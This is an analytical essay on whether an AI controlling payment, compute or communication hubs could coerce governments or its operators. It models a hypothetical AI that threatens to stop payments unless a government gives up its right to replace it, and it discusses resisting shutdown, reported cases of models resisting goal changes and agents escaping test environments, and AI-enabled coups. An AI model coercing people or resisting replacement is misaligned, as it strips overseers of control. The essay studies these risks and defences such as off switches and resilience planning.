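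Switching models is often easier than switching cloud providers. When Claude Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026, its users could return to an older model. But a bank has to test a replacement before trusting it with customers' money. And if both models run in the same company's data centers, the second gives no protection when those data centers fail.

Supervisors mostly regulate this dependence through general rules on technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have plans for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function, including alternatives and a way to move their data. Firms must also report serious failures, and they reported 3,383 major incidents in 2025, according to the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 report on major ICT related incidents* (2026). In November 2025 the same authorities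 named the first 19 technology suppliers they would oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

British rules focus on the service rather than the supplier. Since March 2025, they have required firms to be able to keep important services running in "severe but plausible" scenarios, according to the FCA's *CrowdStrike outage*. A bank could comply by using a second AI model, simpler software or more staff, as long as customers can still pay.

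The ECB tests its emergency payment channel with real payments. *Operational matters* (ECB, 2026) describes a six-hour trial in which the most important banks had to take part. Such tests matter because the ECB's payment system, T2, still fails occasionally. It failed twice within eight days in summer 2026, according to *ECB payment system hit by second outage in a week* (The Paypers).

People could not take over most of the work AI does in payments. Visa processes about 770 million transactions a day. If only one in a thousand needed a human check and each check took five minutes, Visa and its banks would need about 8,000 people working eight-hour days. So a realistic substitute for an AI fraud filter is another filter, perhaps an older one that uses fixed rules and would miss more fraud or block more honest customers.

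## Whether an AI could use such control against people

An AI fraud filter can decline a payment, but this isn't coercion because the filter makes no demand of the cardholder. To coerce people as states have done, an AI would need control of a hub that users couldn't easily replace, and it would have to keep that control even if its owners objected. It would also have to be able to refuse service to some users while serving others, state its demands and convince the users it targeted that it would carry out its threat. No AI system meets all of these conditions today.

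The owners' objections are the biggest obstacle. SWIFT obeyed Washington in 2018 because the United States could punish it. An AI has no comparable power over its owner, who can take away its permissions, replace it with another model or cut the power. The United States also lost little by announcing what it wanted from Iran, but an AI that announced a demand would give its operators a reason to switch it off. It could coerce them only if they could no longer switch it off or if doing so had become too expensive.

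### Compute, payments and communications

An AI that assigned jobs to a cloud company's servers could refuse one customer's jobs while running everyone else's. This could do serious damage, because the customer might need months to move to another company. But the AI would need servers too, in buildings where people control the electricity and replace broken parts. Eventually it would need new chips, which come from the same chain of companies that the United States has used against China. Unlike a government that withholds chips, an AI runs on them, so a long dispute over compute would endanger its own supply.

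Payments are better suited to selective denial, because filters already approve or decline them one by one, far faster than people could. But a bank balance is a legal claim, and courts and central banks decide which records count. If an AI altered the records, a government could void the changes and restore an earlier copy, if someone had kept one. An AI could therefore delay payments more easily than take money. Settlement, which would be the most damaging part for an AI to control, still follows fixed rules.

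In communications, an AI would have more influence over what people see than over whether they can connect. A chatbot or ranking system could leave out a company's products or a politician's arguments without anyone noticing. That could change what people buy or how they vote, but it would make a poor threat, because people can't make concessions to recover something they don't know they have lost.

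An AI that handled messages could also benefit from the panopticon effect. Intelligence agencies collect more than their staff can read, while an AI could examine all of it. Britain found with its telegraph cables that a controller can keep reading messages for years if it's careful about how it acts on what it learns.

### An AI that runs a payment system

The compliance condition from the historical cases also applies to an AI that has somehow gained final authority over a hub. Suppose such an AI runs the main payment system of a country that produces $1 trillion of goods and services a year, or a little under $3 billion a day. If payments stopped completely, the country would lose only $1 billion a day, because people could still do some business with cash and credit. Staff would restore manual and older systems at a steady pace and reach full capacity after T days. The loss would therefore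 average $0.5 billion a day, and the total loss, L, would be $0.5 billion times T.

The AI demands that the government give up its right to replace it. The government values that right at $10 billion, so this is the cost of complying, D. It estimates an 80 percent chance (p) of a stoppage if it refuses. If it agrees, the chance (q) is still 30 percent, because an AI that has made one threat may make another. A target gives in when (p − q)L is greater than D, where L is the loss from a stoppage. The most the government would give up is therefore half of L.

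| Days to restore payments | Total loss from a stoppage | Largest demand worth meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 10 | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 40 | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| 100 | $50 billion | $25 billion |

With these numbers, the government refuses if it can restore payments in less than 40 days. If it trusts the AI less and puts the chance of a stoppage after giving in at 60 percent, the threshold rises to 100 days. An AI that people distrust therefore needs a much stronger position to get the same concession.

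The threat also loses force once the AI carries it out. If restoration takes 60 days, the stoppage will cost the country $30 billion in total. After 30 days, staff have restored half the capacity, and the country has lost $22.5 billion and will lose another $7.5 billion. That remaining loss is less than the $10 billion the demand would cost, so the government would refuse even if giving in were certain to end the stoppage.

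The AI could instead cut off a single bank, as SWIFT did with Iran's banks, and keep the rest of the system running. The cutoff would do less harm and might last longer. But other banks would see that they could be next, and the government would probably start preparing a replacement system for all banks.

All these figures are assumptions, and the real pattern of losses could favor the AI. Firms can often manage for a few days and then run out of cash, so daily losses might rise for several weeks before falling.

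### An AI that acts against its operators

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the most extreme possibility, an AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world completely. Bostrom also argued that an AI with almost any long-term goal would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both would help it reach the goal. But an AI with a decisive strategic advantage would have little reason to bargain over a payment system.

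The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave less attention to a single actor dominating the world in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith's argument has six steps:

- By 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build AIs that can plan, understand their situation and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion.
- People will have strong incentives to build them.
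- It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
- Some of those in use will seek power and do great damage.
- This will grow until humanity has permanently lost power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave the steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, each assuming the earlier steps hold. Their product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10 percent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates the argument and makes explicit the precondition that some AI systems will know they are AIs and whether they are still in training.

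Hubs could matter most in the fifth step, where scattered attempts to gain power either fail or add up. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, sort AI systems by how they would fare in a conflict with people. People can reliably control a low-power system, while a high-power one could reliably overpower them. A moderate-power system might win but would run a real risk of losing. A moderate-power AI would benefit most from controlling a hub, because it could gain something from a threat without winning a fight.

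There is already some evidence of the behavior this route requires. Salib and Goldstein cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had left test environments and broken into other systems. But breaking into a system is very different from controlling it for months while its owners try to take it back.

### Dependence without a threat

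*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control without any AI seeking power. In its account, economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI did most of this work, people would lose much of their influence over economies and governments, even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked.

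Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that rely on oil revenue. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Paying everyone an income from taxes on AI companies would not fully solve the problem. People would have money to spend, but they would rely for it on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

Competition could push companies and governments in this direction even if they saw the danger. A company that checked every AI decision might lose customers to one that didn't, and a country that relied on human officials and soldiers might fall behind its rivals.

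Dependence on a payment system could grow in the same way. Suppose a government could replace an AI system for $5 billion while people who knew the old system still worked there. Ten years later they have retired, and a replacement costs $50 billion. If a replacement would be worth $2 billion a year more to the public than the AI, it would pay for itself in two and a half years in the first case and in 25 years in the second. A government with an election every four years would probably leave the AI in place in the second case, even if nobody had threatened the government.

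This resembles the influence Hirschman described, except that there may be nobody making demands, as a government could in his account. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise traces the danger to the deep integration of many AI systems into society rather than to one agent. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to come after AI is developed, and would concern how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their needs.

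*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. So far AI has advanced quickly enough to support that assumption, but dependence also requires uninterrupted use. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave governments and companies a reason to look for alternatives, and any long outage would do the same.

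In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give another reason for doubt. They distinguish what an AI can do from the power that people give it. Where mistakes have serious consequences, they expect that an AI will first have to perform reliably on less important tasks. Companies can also use engineering safeguards from other fields, such as narrow permissions, monitoring and automatic stops. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

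The two views fit different parts of the economy. The European Central Bank has no competitor that could force it to put an AI in charge of settlement, and it has good reasons not to. Software companies face competition and already let AI write much of their code. Gradual dependence on AI therefore seems more likely to begin with the software that hubs run on than with formal authority over the hubs.

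Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of important decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets and taxing AI revenue. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. Companies gain more by evading a rule when it costs them more money, and countries that reject the rules may grow richer than those that adopt them. They add that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

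### People who use AI to hold the hub

A person could use an AI to control a hub even if the AI had no goals of its own. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could help a small group seize power because the group would need less cooperation from others. In the past, coup leaders needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse. AI systems could do much of this work for a leader they had been built to obey. An insider could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty before others began using them, or keep the most capable models for a small group.

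The need for cooperation has also restrained the people who control today's hubs. When Elon Musk reportedly had Starlink coverage cut in Ukraine in 2022, he needed employees to carry out the order, and people who knew about it later spoke to journalists. If AI systems did those jobs, an owner could cut off a town or a political party without asking anyone who might object.

This route requires fewer new assumptions than the others. The owner of a hub already has legal authority over it, can state a demand and decide whether the losses are worth it. Courts, other officials and rival companies could still resist, as they can today. The owner would need some people to maintain the buildings and power lines, at least until robots could do it.

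A comment on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who attempted a coup with AI's help would make it very easy for misaligned AI to seize power itself, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and could not easily use other people to control it.

Measures against one of these dangers can worsen the other. An AI that always obeys its owner is less likely to turn against its operators, but it's also more useful to an owner who wants to misuse a hub. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups and want several institutions to share access to the most capable ones. An AI that refuses illegal orders has a little independence from its owner, which becomes dangerous if the AI misjudges what is illegal. Requiring two institutions to approve any large cutoff would guard against both a rogue owner and a rogue AI, though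 it would slow the response to a real attack.

### What stands behind a hub

Belgium has police and courts that can enforce an order to SWIFT, and the United States can threaten companies with losing access to the world's largest economy. An AI has no police or courts of its own and no market to close to companies. Under current law an AI is its owner's property, and Salib and Goldstein expect police and other officials to help the owner if the AI resists being switched off. A state can also survive losing a hub. Britain gave up most of its financial measures against Germany in 1914 but still had its navy, taxes and territory. An AI whose only power came from one payment system would have no power left if it lost that system.

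In other respects an AI could be in a stronger position than a state, because competing companies might all rely on it. Four companies might each handle a quarter of a country's payments, and a customer of one could easily switch to another. In the earlier formula with an elasticity of 5, losing one company raises the cost of payment services by about 7 percent. If three of them relied on the same AI and it stopped serving their customers, the cost would rise by about 41 percent. If all four relied on it, customers would have no alternative. A regulator could not detect this danger from the companies' market shares alone.

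Several hubs could also fail together. Staff restoring payments by hand would need phones and computers, and an AI that controlled those too could make T much longer. Salib and Goldstein think that copies of an AI system could act as a single decision-maker if they had the same goals and could coordinate. States find coordination harder, as the United States and Europe did over Iran.

An AI would also have no voters, bankers or exporters to worry about, so it might credibly make threats that would hurt a government too much to carry out. But being switched off would end its pursuit of whatever goal it had, so it might be much more cautious than a government that expects to survive a failed policy.

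People also control the chips and electricity that an AI needs to keep running. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) notes that once a dangerous system exists, governments have to focus on *inference*, the running of a trained model, because restricting training would come too late. Control of chips and electricity gives people strong leverage over a model that runs in one company's data centers, but less if copies run on machines with many owners in many countries, since all of them would have to act.

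### Trade as a restraint

Salib and Goldstein worry that owners' power to switch off an AI could itself cause a conflict. They model this as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. People and AIs each choose whether to attack, by trying to disable the other side for good, or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000 points. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side scores higher by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

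The model depends on the order of the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might describe the situation better, but they consider the prisoner's dilemma plausible and the hardest case to solve.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help much. Salib and Goldstein explain that an AI that expects its owner to switch it off has nothing more to lose by disobeying. Suppose a company would certainly switch off an AI that disobeyed, and has a 90 percent chance of replacing it within a year even if it obeys. Obeying reduces the AI's risk by only 10 percentage points. In the compliance condition, q is almost as high as p, so even the threat of a terrible loss gives the AI little reason to comply.

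Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might then provide a medical discovery in exchange for computing time. If trade raised the payoff for peace to, say, 8,000 points each, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. Each would still attack if it expected the other to, so the two sides would need a way to reassure each other, which Salib and Goldstein think the law could provide.

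Trade could remain worthwhile even if AIs became better than people at everything. Suppose an AI could spend an hour either repairing a server or doing research worth $1,000. If a person takes five hours to do the repair and charges $200, the AI gains $800 by hiring them. Economists call this *comparative advantage*. It would no longer protect people if AIs had unlimited time and computing power, or if both sides needed a scarce resource such as energy and keeping people alive used too much of it. Kulveit and colleagues similarly fear that AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

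The history of network hubs suggests a more basic weakness in this argument. Trade between countries gave them reasons to avoid war, but it also created the hubs that governments later used for coercion. An AI that earned money from a payment system would have a good reason not to destroy it, but the system's users would still depend on it, and the AI could use that dependence to demand better terms. In the earlier example, a government that needed more than 40 days to restore payments would give in to the threat, so the AI would get its $10 billion concession, possibly without stopping any payments.

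AI property rights could also make owners' objections easier to overcome, because a company could not simply switch off a system it no longer owned. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could use its wealth to become more powerful. They would forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight and from buying weapons or political influence, and would require them to disclose how they use computing power. They also oppose giving AIs broad rights to privacy or to copy themselves.

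### Switching off an AI that runs everywhere

An off switch can deter an AI even if it doesn't always work. In Salib and Goldstein's model, an AI gets 5,000 points for attacking peaceful people and 3,000 for keeping the peace. If an emergency switch had a 50 percent chance of leaving an attacking AI with nothing, its expected gain from attacking would fall to 2,500, less than it would get from peace. Any chance above 40 percent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein also suggest an emergency system that could cripple production of the most advanced chips. This might harm an AI far more than it would harm people, because most ordinary computing uses older hardware.

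More drastic measures would hurt people badly. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organization RAND, examines three that a country might in principle take quickly and alone against a dangerous AI spread around the world: high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics over a wide area; a global internet shutdown; and specialized AI tools built to fight the rogue system. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* reports that the internet has too many cables and backup routes for a global shutdown to be feasible. Vermeer told Vox that people propose such "wild options" as if they were viable.

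A government's threat to shut down the internet would also be hard to believe. Hospitals, banks and water companies would lose their connections along with the AI, and some might take much longer than the AI to recover. If the government carried out the threat, it would soon face complaints like those Britain faced in 1914.

Officials would first have to establish that an AI was responsible. RAND ran an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* identifies attributing the attack as a key need, because attribution would shape the international response. An AI that wanted a concession would have to make itself known, which would partly solve this problem. But a government or criminal group could pretend to be a rogue AI to avoid retaliation.

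Smaller preparations may therefore be more useful than a last resort that nobody wants to use. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that countries should make resilience central to their AI strategies as AI agents take on more tasks. For a payment system, that could mean keeping a separate copy of the records, training staff to work without the AI and testing a replacement that uses a different model.

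Such preparations would limit what an AI could demand and also make it cheaper for people to act first. In the earlier example, switching off the AI would stop payments just as if the AI had stopped them itself. If restoring them took 60 days, the government would lose $30 billion by switching it off, so it might tolerate a good deal of bad behavior. A tested replacement that was ready in two days would reduce the loss to $1 billion.
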